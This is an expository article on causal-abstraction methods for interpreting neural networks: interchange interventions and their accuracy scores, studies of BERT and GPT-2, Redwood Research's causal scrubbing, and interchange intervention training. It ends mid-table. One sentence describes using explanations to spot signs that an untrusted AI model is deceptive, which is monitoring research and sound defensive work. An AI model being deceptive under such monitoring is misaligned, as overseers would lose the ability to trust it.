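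### Which claims count as explanations

Under this standard, a claim about a network's internal algorithm needs a high-level model, an alignment between that model and the network, and evidence that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Several common kinds of claim meet only part of this standard.

| Claim | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a property at some location | A map from activations to values, which could be part of τ | Evidence of what happens when the location takes another value |
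| A location has a high attribution score | The size of its effect on the output | A variable for the location to represent, and a rule for how the network uses it |
| A simple model imitates the network's outputs | A high-level model that matches at the input and output | An alignment for everything in between |
| "It compares the numbers and picks the larger" | An idea for a high-level model | Exact variables and rules, an alignment, and tests |

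The last claim is false under the natural alignment, even though it sounds right for the small network above and fits all of its outputs. The 2023 version of the theory paper warns against judging explanations by how plausible or useful people find them, because those judgments may be unrelated to the network's internal process. A verbal description can become an explanation only after someone writes it as a causal model that could fail a test.

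The popular method LIME produces imitation claims. It fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to a network's behavior on inputs close to a given one. Its developers see an advantage in not having to look inside the network. Geiger and colleagues object that two networks with the same behavior but different internal structures will receive the same explanation. LIME can support claims about which outputs follow from which inputs, but not about the steps in between. Under the theory, an input-output claim still counts as a causal model, with only two variables.

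Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful. Every network is an exact transformation of itself, so even a complete list of its weights passes. Researchers have to ensure separately that the high-level model has few variables, each with an intuitive meaning. Passing also doesn't rule out a more detailed description, as the program that memorizes MoNLI's noun pairs showed.

### Implementing a computation and representing a fact

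The same condition can serve as an answer to the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues propose the principle "No Computation without Abstraction", which holds that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a lossless re-expression of the system's variables, which they call a translation.

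The group's main example is a task from research on children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or within neither. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that compares them. When the group trained a network on this kind of task, they could not align these variables with sets of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the activations.

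The paper uses the algorithm to explain what it means for part of a system to represent something. Suppose the second pair consists of faces, and B₂ is the variable for whether they match. Following earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, the authors require three things:

- **Information:** B₂ carries information about whether the faces match.
- **Use:** The system uses that information to perform the task.
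- **Misrepresentation:** B₂ can be wrong. If both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to "different", the final answer will be wrong too.

The activations aligned with B₂ inherit its content, because they play the same causal role. A successful probe meets only the first requirement.

The main objection is that the principle may be too easy to satisfy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost everything implements almost every computation. Many philosophers hoped causal requirements would solve this problem. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if translations are unrestricted and a few mild assumptions hold, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

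The tiny addition network from the group's 2021 paper shows how this can happen. Its first neuron holds i + j, but the output depends only on its second, which holds the full sum. We can also describe these two neurons with the variables S, the value of the first neuron, and W, the second neuron minus the first. On every input, S is i + j, W is k, and the output is S + W. To set S to 9 while W stays at 3, we must set the first neuron to 9 and the second to 12, so the output is 12. In this description, the network does add the first two digits before the third. No rotation of the three neurons gives this description, so whether the algorithm explains the network depends on which translations we allow.

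Geiger and colleagues reply that even a strange translation specifies how to control the network in high-level terms, one variable at a time. On Woodward's view of causation, this kind of control is the mark of a good explanation, so they are inclined to accept the principle as sufficient as well as necessary for implementation. But they concede that some translations are so complex that nobody could find or use them, which makes it harder to count them as explanations.

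The addition network shows why this reply is not fully convincing. The intervention on S works only because it also overwrites the second neuron, which doesn't depend on the first. The intervention lets us control the output, but the network never uses the sum of the first two digits as an intermediate step.

They also reply that people usually want explanations to predict behavior in new situations. If a child solves the matching task with a general algorithm, the child should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. A contrived translation gives no reason to expect this, while a simple one, such as a linear map, is more likely to reflect how the system works. They cite the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models and then predicted the models' behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

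This reply is more convincing, but it raises the standard of explanation. Even an alignment that matches perfectly on one set of inputs must also hold on inputs not used to find it. The authors say that the variables should be "native to how the system works" but don't define this formally, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks.

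## Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

Proving by experiment that a high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network would require testing every matching pair of interventions. Researchers can't do that for a trained network, so they test a sample, usually of interchange interventions.

### The interchange intervention and its score

Suppose a hypothesis H has a variable X, and we align X with Z, the activations at some location in the network L. For a base input b and a source input s:

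- Z(s) is the value of Z when the network processes s, and X(s) is the value of X when H processes s.
- L[Z ← Z(s)](b) is the network's output on b after we replace Z with Z(s).
- H[X ← X(s)](b) is the output of H on b after we set X to X(s).

The pair (b, s) is a match if the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches in a chosen set of pairs P:

IIA = (number of pairs in P where L[Z ← Z(s)](b) = H[X ← X(s)](b)) ÷ (number of pairs in P)

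Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Choose the pairs, normally from inputs that the network already answers correctly.
2. For each pair, run H on the source, copy the value of X into its run on the base, and note the output. This is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and record Z. Then run it on the base with the recorded activations in place of its own.
4. Compare the network's output with the prediction.
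5. Count the matches and divide by the number of pairs.

Leaving out inputs that the network gets wrong keeps its ordinary mistakes from counting against the hypothesis. The resulting score is therefore not evidence of how the network arrives at its wrong answers.

### Two origins and several names

Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the interchange intervention in their 2020 study of MoNLI, a dataset about nouns and negation. Before any training on negated examples, their BERT model scored 94 percent on examples without "not" and 2 percent on examples with it, so it was apparently ignoring the word. After training on some negated examples, it scored 90 percent on other negated examples with unfamiliar nouns. Geiger and colleagues then looked for *lexrel*, the relation between the two nouns, at 36 locations in the model. Probes detected it at 34 of them, so probing did little to narrow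 the search.

After a preliminary round of swaps, the researchers focused on the third layer, above the conclusion's noun. They tried every ordered pair of examples there, about seven million swaps, and searched for groups of examples in which every swap matched the INFER program. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸. Still, the largest group contains under 4 percent of MoNLI's examples and involves only 13 of its 69 more specific nouns. The search was quick and approximate, so it may have missed larger groups. The paper calls the method "not yet formally grounded", and the 2021 study grounded it formally by connecting it to causal abstraction.

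Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues developed a similar technique to study gender bias in the language model GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". They did the same with attention heads, the components that move information between words, using sentences with "she" and "he". Changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

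Both papers intervene on the network in the same way, but Vig and colleagues measure how far the output moves, without a high-level model to predict what it should become. Their results show which components carry the bias, but not what algorithm those components implement.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses "activation patching" for any replacement of activations, including with zeros, averages or random noise. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, propose treating "activation patch" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", which always takes its replacement value from a run on another input.

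### The 2021 study of BERT

The group's first large test used MQNLI, the dataset of sentences with several quantifiers, and its tree-shaped natural logic model. BERT scored 88.5 percent on the hardest version of MQNLI, while a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence in both directions, scored 46.3 percent. BERT's score fell to about 49 percent without its general language training and to 54.5 percent without the labels for phrases inside each sentence.

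Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT did well because it had learned something like the tree. They tested each node separately. In a simplified example, with a verb added here, the base pair is "Some happy baker sleeps" and "No baker sleeps", a contradiction. The source pair is "Every happy person sleeps" and "Some happy baker sleeps", an entailment. The relation between the noun phrases is entailment in the base (a happy baker is a baker) and reverse entailment in the source. Copying the source's relation into the base turns the problem into one like "Some happy person sleeps" and "No baker sleeps", so the predicted label is neutral.

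For each network, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples that it answered correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs. They ran the swap on every pair for 14 nodes at 11 layers of BERT, at a few word positions chosen for each node. Each of the 154 combinations of node and layer took a little over an hour on one graphics processor.

They drew a graph instead of reporting IIA, with the examples as points, and connected two examples if swapping worked in both directions. They then looked for the largest clique, a group in which every example is connected to every other. The abstraction holds without exception within a clique, which an average score can't guarantee for any set of inputs. The table shows the largest clique for some of the nodes, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

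| Relation between the two sentences' | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| object noun phrases | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| negations | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| object adjectives | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| subject quantifiers | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| verb phrases | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| subject noun phrases | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| subject nouns | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The best result was a clique of 383 examples for the object noun phrases, at the fourth layer above the premise's object adjective. A clique that large is hard to get by accident. If one swap in ten failed at random, IIA would be 90 percent, but the largest clique among 1,000 examples would have fewer than 50 members. But the pairs within the clique make up only about 15 percent of the million pairs, and the hypothesis has exceptions in every larger group.

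The altered hypotheses, in which the relation between the object noun phrases depended on more or fewer than its four words, all did worse, though not always by much. The clique fell to 8.8 percent without the two adjectives and to 14.1 percent without the two nouns. But it was still 33.8 percent without the premise's object noun alone, and 37.2 percent when the relation also depended on the premise's subject noun, only 11 examples short of the original. The study therefore gives good evidence that BERT used a relation involving the object adjectives and nouns, and weaker evidence that it used exactly these four words.

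As in the MoNLI study, probes were much less selective than swaps. They detected the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location, while swaps showed that only a few locations affected the output in the right way.

### Which pairs test a hypothesis

Many swaps should leave the output unchanged, and a location that has no effect on the output passes all of these tests. Geiger and colleagues therefore call a pair "impactful" if the high-level model predicts a change in the output, and they count only cliques with at least one impactful pair. One such pair is enough to show that the network uses the variable, but it is a lenient requirement for a group of 383.

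MoNLI shows how much the choice of pairs matters. In half of its examples *lexrel* is "forward", and in the other half it is "reverse". Suppose a network answers every example correctly, and we align *lexrel* with one of three kinds of location. Its IIA then follows from the makeup of the dataset:

| What the location holds | All pairs | Pairs where the label should change | Pairs where the label should change and only one input contains "not" |
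|---|---|---|---|
| *lexrel* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the final label | 51% | 51% | 0% |
| nothing the network uses | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A score of 50 percent on all pairs is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis. Pairs that should leave the label unchanged are still useful for detecting a location that holds more information than *lexrel*. For example, if two inputs have the same *lexrel* but only one contains "not", copying *lexrel* between them should leave the output unchanged, while copying the final label changes it. It is best to report scores for the two kinds of pairs separately.

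Researchers must also decide how many places to change at once. The 2021 study swapped one variable at a time, so it didn't test whether BERT combines the relations as the whole tree does. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyzes what such tests can miss. If head A feeds into head B, patching A makes B recompute from A's new output, while patching B leaves A's output unchanged. Neither test shows what happens when A has a new output and B has one that doesn't follow from it, so two theories that differ only in that situation will fit the data equally well.

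The proof covers an idealized case in which each part's output depends linearly on the others' and the theories are formulas with terms up to the third degree. In this case, changing one part at a time leaves 30 percent of the dimensions of the space of theories untested when there are two parts, and 71 percent when there are five.

Real networks were less extreme. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always gave some evidence about the interaction between the two parts. But in 171 of those runs, patching both parts together made the interaction more than ten times as visible (in mean square). Kadu and colleagues also directly measured one well-studied connection between two heads in GPT-2 small. Changing the first head altered the second head's effect by a median of only 2.6 percent of its usual size, so single patches would have been a good guide there. They regard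 this result as exploratory.

### Sorting inputs by whether the abstraction holds

An IIA of 80 percent could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for most inputs and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, return to the graph from the 2021 study to tell these cases apart. Icard and Geiger are the paper's senior authors. The method has four steps:

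1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a promising alignment by any standard method.
3. Connect the inputs whose swaps work in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98 percent of pairs are connected. This group is the "target bucket".
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. Its inputs can be labels written by people or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

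The last step tests whether the sorting also works for inputs outside the original graph. Without it, a high score within the bucket would mean little, since the method chose those inputs because their swaps succeeded.

Li and colleagues first trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between symbols. It reached 99.7 percent accuracy. They began with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, and found a location in layer 7 with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78 percent. The buckets at this location differed in whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a location that holds only C looks as if it holds the answer.

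If the location holds only C, a swap fails when C is false in the source and "A and B" has different values in the two inputs. With A, B and C independent and each true half the time, this happens in about 19 percent of pairs (0.5 × 0.375). The expected IIA is therefore 81 percent, close to the measured score. A location with no effect would score 53 percent.

They then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. The final hypothesis was "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two always give the same answers. Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, but they already had labels for A, B and C, which made it easy to see how the buckets differed. In a task that nobody has analyzed, someone would first have to think of the right labels.

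Their second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model. It received ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of the pairs in the graph were connected. The target bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the hypothesis worked at the ends of the list but failed in the middle. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Geiger had earlier found the same pattern by checking each position. IIA on new inputs was 90 percent when a classifier selected them by position alone and 98 percent when it used SAE features.

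The third test, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, was about the language spoken in a city. The researchers swapped a learned subspace of the activations, and the IIA was only 14.3 percent. Sorting produced one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 percent.

These two high scores are weak evidence that the subspace represents language. If both cities are English-speaking, the swap should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The 2021 study guarded against this by requiring an impactful pair, but Li and colleagues' definition of a consistent group does not. The result is more useful as a diagnosis, because it shows that the alignment fails when a swap should change the language.

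### Margins of error for intervention scores

An IIA measured on a sample of pairs is an estimate, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats it like a survey result. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions the score should cover and how likely each is. The true score is the average over that population, and each swap is a random draw from it.

If researchers fix the number of draws n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true score. For 1,000 draws and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

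People often check the results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see, which makes this margin too small. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. After 5,000 draws, the simplest kind has a margin of 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a sample size fixed in advance.

A more efficient kind uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true score, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every draw, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so we can reject any value whose gambler reaches that amount. When the results vary little, we can reject wrong values quickly.

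Asiaee tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. He simplified its second hidden layer in several ways, such as keeping only 256 of the 512 units. Each test used two images. In both the original and the simplified network, every remaining unit had a probability p of taking its value from the second image. He then checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit.

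The scores depended heavily on p. Keeping the 256 units whose activations varied most gave a score of 69 percent at p = 0.5 and 99 percent at p = 0.1. Even 256 units chosen at random scored 95 percent at p = 0.1, up from 52 percent at p = 0.5. A fidelity score above 90 percent may therefore reflect the mildness of the interventions more than the quality of the explanation.

For the best method at p = 0.1, the betting approach needed 64 tests to establish that the true score was at least 90 percent, while the simpler approach needed 1,141.

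A second experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted sentence, restored a few attention heads, and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name returned. Sets of 3 to 13 heads all recovered between 96 and 97 percent. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 7 points with the simpler approach and 0.5 points with betting, so the simpler approach could not separate any of these sets, and even with betting the larger ones were nearly tied.

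Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this as long as some tests come from the original population and researchers weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling. In his experiments, this helped find failures but roughly doubled the number of tests needed to confirm one of the high scores.

These ideas are also reasons for caution about the 2021 BERT study. Its million pairs reuse the same 1,000 examples, so they contain much less information than a million independent draws. It also reported the best of dozens of locations for each variable, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. One of Asiaee's remedies is to divide the permitted error δ by the number of candidates, which widens every margin. Such corrections address only sampling error, so a test made up entirely of swaps that should change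 nothing could still produce a high score with a very narrow margin.

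## Causal scrubbing, a similar test developed separately

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed another way to test a hypothesis about a network's internal algorithm. Like the interchange intervention, its method copies activations from one input to another. But it makes only the copies that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right, then measures how much the network's performance drops.

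### How scrubbing works

The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the proposed algorithm, and a pairing between the two. The smaller graph and the pairing are close to the Stanford group's high-level model and alignment. Leaving part of the network out of the pairing amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter.

Take again the network that adds x, y and z, and the hypothesis that location L₁ holds x + y and L₂ holds z. Scrubbing then works as follows:

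1. Pick a random reference input, such as (1, 2, 3). The correct answer is 6.
2. For L₁, pick a random input with the same x + y, such as (3, 0, 7). For L₂, pick one with the same z, such as (8, 5, 3).
3. Work backwards from each location. L₁ should depend on x and y but not on z, so compute its activations with x = 3, y = 0 and a random z. L₂ should depend only on z, so use z = 3 and random values for x and y.
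4. Give everything else that feeds into the output its activations from a random input.
5. Let the network compute its output from these pieces, and score it against the reference answer, 6.
6. Repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the average score with that of the unaltered network.

In a deeper network, the third step continues layer by layer until it reaches the input. The score is usually the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

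Redwood calls these replacements resampling ablations. An ablation disables part of a network to test whether the rest depends on it, and researchers often do this by setting activations to zero or to their average. Redwood objects that the network may never produce such values in normal operation, so the result can reflect the effect of unusual values. An activation from a random input is one the network does normally produce, but it is unrelated to the input being processed.

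### The addition network under both tests

The earlier interchange intervention copied L₁ from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), and the network had to output 12. Scrubbing never makes this copy, because x + y is 9 in one input and 3 in the other. It copies only from inputs with the same x + y, such as (3, 0, 7), and the output should still be 6. Interchange interventions therefore test whether changing a variable has the right effect on the output, while scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when everything else changes.

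Scrubbing can still show that a hypothesis leaves out something important. Suppose someone claims that the only thing that matters about L₁ is whether x + y is odd or even. Scrubbing may now copy L₁ from (4, 5, 6), since 3 and 9 are both odd, and the network outputs 12 instead of 6. With digits from 0 to 9, only about 13 percent of the permitted copies preserve x + y, so the network would get about 87 percent of its sums wrong.

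The parity claim is false as an explanation of the total, but it passes if we only want to explain whether the total is odd or even, because 12 and 6 are both even. Interchange interventions lead to the same conclusions, because a model that has only the parity of x + y can predict the parity of the total but not the total.

Both tests also detect information that a network doesn't use. In the tiny network from the Stanford group's 2021 paper, the answer comes entirely from the second neuron. If a hypothesis leaves out this neuron, scrubbing can replace its value with the one it takes on a random input, and the network then outputs that input's sum.

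### A network that checks parentheses

In one of its own tests, Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a small network, built like a language model, that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. Redwood hypothesized that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two would check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third would check that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second.

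Redwood reported the results on a scale where 100 percent is the loss of the unaltered network (0.0003) and 0 percent is the loss after shuffling the correct answers (4.30).

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What each of the three heads checks | 93% |
| The same, plus how two heads check the counts | 88% |
| The same, plus how the other head checks the nesting | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

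Scores fall as hypotheses become more detailed, because each added claim allows more replacements. The test of the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The 72 percent score, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22, is worse than a program could get by ignoring the string. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26 percent chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57, or 87 percent on Redwood's scale. The scrubbed network did classify 82 percent of strings correctly, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced", but it gave high probabilities to its wrong answers.

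A hypothesis can also score high while missing a detail. An earlier version of the first hypothesis left out the check for an opening parenthesis and still recovered 88 percent. The researchers could not tell from that score what was missing, and found the improvement by comparing two versions.

Redwood also tested a common account of induction heads, which help a language model continue text it saw earlier in the same passage. The simple version of the account recovered 35 percent of performance. This rose to 86 percent after the researchers added several more routes for information.

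### Which wrong hypotheses each test accepts

Erik Jenner and co-authors (2023) compared the two tests in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They note that a resampling ablation and an interchange intervention are the same operation, and they expect the tests to agree often in practice. But each test can accept a wrong hypothesis that the other rejects.

| Problem with the hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
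|---|---|---|
| It includes an invented step that never affects the output | Accept | Accept |
| It says that every location stores the whole input | Reject | Accept |
| It is wrong about individual outputs, but the errors cancel out | Reject | Can accept |
| It fails only when one location sends values from different inputs to different places | Can accept | Can reject |

For the addition network, the claim in the second row would be that L₁ and L₂ both store all three digits. The only input that agrees with (1, 2, 3) on all three is (1, 2, 3) itself, so scrubbing changes nothing and the claim gets a perfect score. An interchange test requires a rule for what happens when L₁ stores (4, 5, 6) and L₂ stores (1, 2, 3). A rule that adds the digits at L₁ predicts 15, but the network outputs 12. The only rule that always works takes two digits from L₁ and the third from L₂, which is the original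 algorithm again.

Scrubbing doesn't need such a rule because it never compares the proposed algorithm's output with the network's. Redwood's researchers devised a guessing game to show how badly this can go wrong. In each round, the network can either guess a bit that it cannot compute or answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A correct guess earns 2 points in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy rounds and 20 in hard ones. The best strategy is to guess only in easy rounds, which earns 0.25 points per round on average if both kinds are equally common.

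Now suppose the hypothesis falsely says that the network answers hard rounds correctly. Half the time, scrubbing replaces a hard round with an easy one where the network's guess happens to be right for the hard round, which raises the average score to about 2.6 points. Gains like this can hide losses from other parts of a hypothesis. An interchange test would reject the hypothesis before any swap, because the network outputs "I don't know" in hard rounds and the proposed algorithm doesn't.

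The last row of the table comes from what Redwood calls treeification. Suppose location B feeds into both C and the output. An ordinary interchange intervention on B sends the same new value to both. Scrubbing treats each path through the network as a separate branch, so C can receive B's value from one input while the output receives it from another, as long as what B is supposed to represent has the same value on both inputs. This can expose extra information in B that matters only when the two copies match. But the number of paths, and with it the computation the test requires, can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

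*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest standard and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. But the comparison by Jenner and co-authors doesn't support a single ranking, because treeification makes scrubbing stricter in some cases.

They also show why early interchange experiments, which changed one variable at a time, could miss errors that scrubbing would find. If a network computes the same answer five times and takes a majority vote, changing one copy never changes the result, so a hypothesis that wrongly gives the copies different jobs can still pass. Later versions of the Stanford method fix this problem by allowing several changes at once.

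Neither test can show how a network encodes a variable, so that question needs a different experiment. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a network that stores 1/x where the hypothesis has x. When x is positive, two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, and vice versa, so no swap can distinguish the two encodings. The Stanford group's definition doesn't count the mismatch as an error, because its map τ can translate 1/x into x.

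### Rewriting the network's graph

Redwood allows researchers to rewrite the network's graph before running the test, as long as its output stays the same on every input in the dataset. This lets them state hypotheses about part of a component's output. For example, they can split an attention head's output into the part that a simple formula predicts and the remaining error, and claim that only the first part matters.

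Jenner and co-authors set the choice of graph aside, but it came up in the comments on their post. One commenter argued that the usual division of a network into heads has no special status, and that scrubbing encourages people to choose whatever division suits the hypothesis. Jenner replied that if any rewriting is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation.

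The tiny addition network supports Jenner's concern. Suppose we rewrite its output as the first neuron (i + j) plus the difference between the second neuron and the first (k). The claim that the network adds i and j before adding k then passes scrubbing perfectly. Unrestricted translations cause the same problem for the Stanford group's theory.

### How independently the two groups worked

By the end of 2021, the Stanford group had published three papers that used interchange interventions. The related-work sections of Redwood's post and an earlier draft cite none of them. The draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, includes an invitation to apply for a research program by November 8. Both sections discuss ablations, a patching method called causal tracing, and work on "heuristic explanations" by the Alignment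 Research Center, another AI safety organization. They acknowledge strong inspiration from a study of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects.

A reader soon commented that causal scrubbing seemed very similar to Stanford's method. One reply called it "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Jenner answered that the two looked like different implementations of the same basic idea, though he later decided that treeification mattered more than he had thought. His 2023 comparison, which acknowledges feedback from both Geiger and Redwood's Lawrence Chan, says that the approaches developed "mostly independently". The missing citations fit that account, though they don't prove that nobody at Redwood had seen the earlier papers.

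The Stanford group later devoted a section to Redwood's causal scrubbing in the journal version of its theory paper, which Geiger and colleagues revised in December 2024. They observe that scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose source inputs and never intervenes on that model. Under their theory, scrubbing therefore doesn't test whether the model is a causal abstraction of the network. They classify it as an ablation method that tests whether a behavior survives a certain kind of disruption.

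The two groups also had different goals for their tests. The Stanford group started from theories of language and looked for explanations that people could understand. Redwood Research wanted an automatic check, similar to a software test, that would give a whole explanation a single score and help larger teams work on larger models. It also hoped to use explanations that people wouldn't need to understand. For example, a program might compare explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted one take similar actions, and look for signs that the untrusted one is deceptive.

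Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method. In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris said that the method's core contribution was its negative results and that these had led Redwood to stop. He doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, and recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. He thought few people had adopted scrubbing because it was annoying to implement and "makes your explanations look bad".

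### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both tests still appear in overviews of the field, such as the review of related work in Asiaee's 2026 paper.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) uses the name "causal scrubbing" for a narrower experiment. The researchers keep a small region of activations from one recording, replace the rest with activations from another recording chosen at random, and check whether the model can still decode speech. This tests whether the region contains enough information, but not what algorithm the model uses to process it.

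*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to replacing activations with their average. Redwood's researchers also developed a simpler related method called path patching. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it tests only whether a particular path through the network matters for a task.

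Researchers still use interchange interventions directly, including in the 2026 work on sorting inputs by whether a hypothesis holds. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also suggests them, along with activation patching and mean ablation, in its instructions for AI agents that test hypotheses. The instructions don't mention causal scrubbing.

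## Training a network to follow a causal model

Researchers can use interchange interventions to train a network as well as test it. In interchange intervention training (IIT), they choose a causal model and a location in the network for each of its variables, then adjust the network's weights until swapping activations at those locations has the effects the causal model predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced the method to make networks interpretable and better at handling inputs unlike their training data.

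### The loss and its gradients

In ordinary training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight to reduce it. IIT does the same for a network in the middle of a swap, and takes the correct answer from the causal model. With high-level model H, its variable X, the network L and the aligned location Z, the IIT loss is:

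Σ Loss(H[X ← X(s)](b), L[Z ← Z(s)](b)), summed over pairs of a base input b and a source input s

In the addition example, if we copy L₁ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the correct answer is 12. Researchers usually add the loss from such altered runs to the ordinary loss, so that the network also learns to answer unaltered inputs. The same kind of loss can train a map of the activations while the network stays fixed, as in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026).

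Suppose the network outputs 11 after this swap. It may have stored 4 + 5 badly at L₁, processed the 3 badly elsewhere, or combined the two badly afterwards. Training should be able to correct all three mistakes, so the copied activations can't be treated as constants. Write the output as f(Z(s), R(b)), where R(b) is everything else that the later layers receive from the base run. For a weight θ that comes before the swap, the chain rule gives:

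df/dθ = (∂f/∂Z) · dZ(s)/dθ + (∂f/∂R) · dR(b)/dθ

The first term flows back through the source run and the second through the base run, so the same weight can receive two corrections from one swap. Without the first term, this example could train the network to read L₁ differently, but not to store anything different there.

If the IIT loss is zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, provided that the loss on a pair is zero only when the two outputs agree. A loss is never negative, so a total of zero means that every pair has a loss of zero. Every swap therefore matches, which is what abstraction requires. This result covers one intermediate variable and all pairs of inputs. In practice, researchers train on a sample of pairs and the loss stays above zero, so they still have to measure IIA on new pairs.

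The converse fails because a network can give the right answer without being fully confident in it. Its outputs then match the causal model's, but the loss is positive.

### A two-input network, before and after one update

A small network that computes "p and q" illustrates both points. True counts as 1 and false as 0. The first neuron computes 0.45p + 0.05q, and the second computes 0.05p + 0.5q. The network adds these two values, subtracts 1, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

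| p, q | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are correct. In the causal model, V₁ copies p, V₂ copies q, and the output is "true" if both are true. We align V₁ with the first neuron and V₂ with the second. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, so there are 32 swaps for the two variables.

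The causal model predicts "true" when the first neuron's value comes from an input where p is true and the second's comes from an input where q is true. There are four such combinations:

| | Second neuron from (true, true) | Second neuron from (false, true) |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron from (true, true) | 0.05 | 0 |
| First neuron from (true, false) | 0 | −0.05 |

Only the first output is above zero, so three combinations fail. Each can arise from copying either the first neuron or the second, so 6 of the 32 swaps fail and the IIA is 81.25 percent. The network fails because it depends on the small weights of 0.05 that connect each neuron to the other input. When both inputs are true, these weights add 0.10 to the total, which exceeds the threshold by only 0.05.

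One training step fixes this. Take (false, true) as the base and copy the first neuron from (true, false). The neurons are now at 0.45 and 0.50, a state that no real input produces. The output is −0.05, but the causal model predicts "true". The published weights after the update correspond to a step with the standard logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Weight | Before | After | Correction flows through |
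|---|---|---|---|
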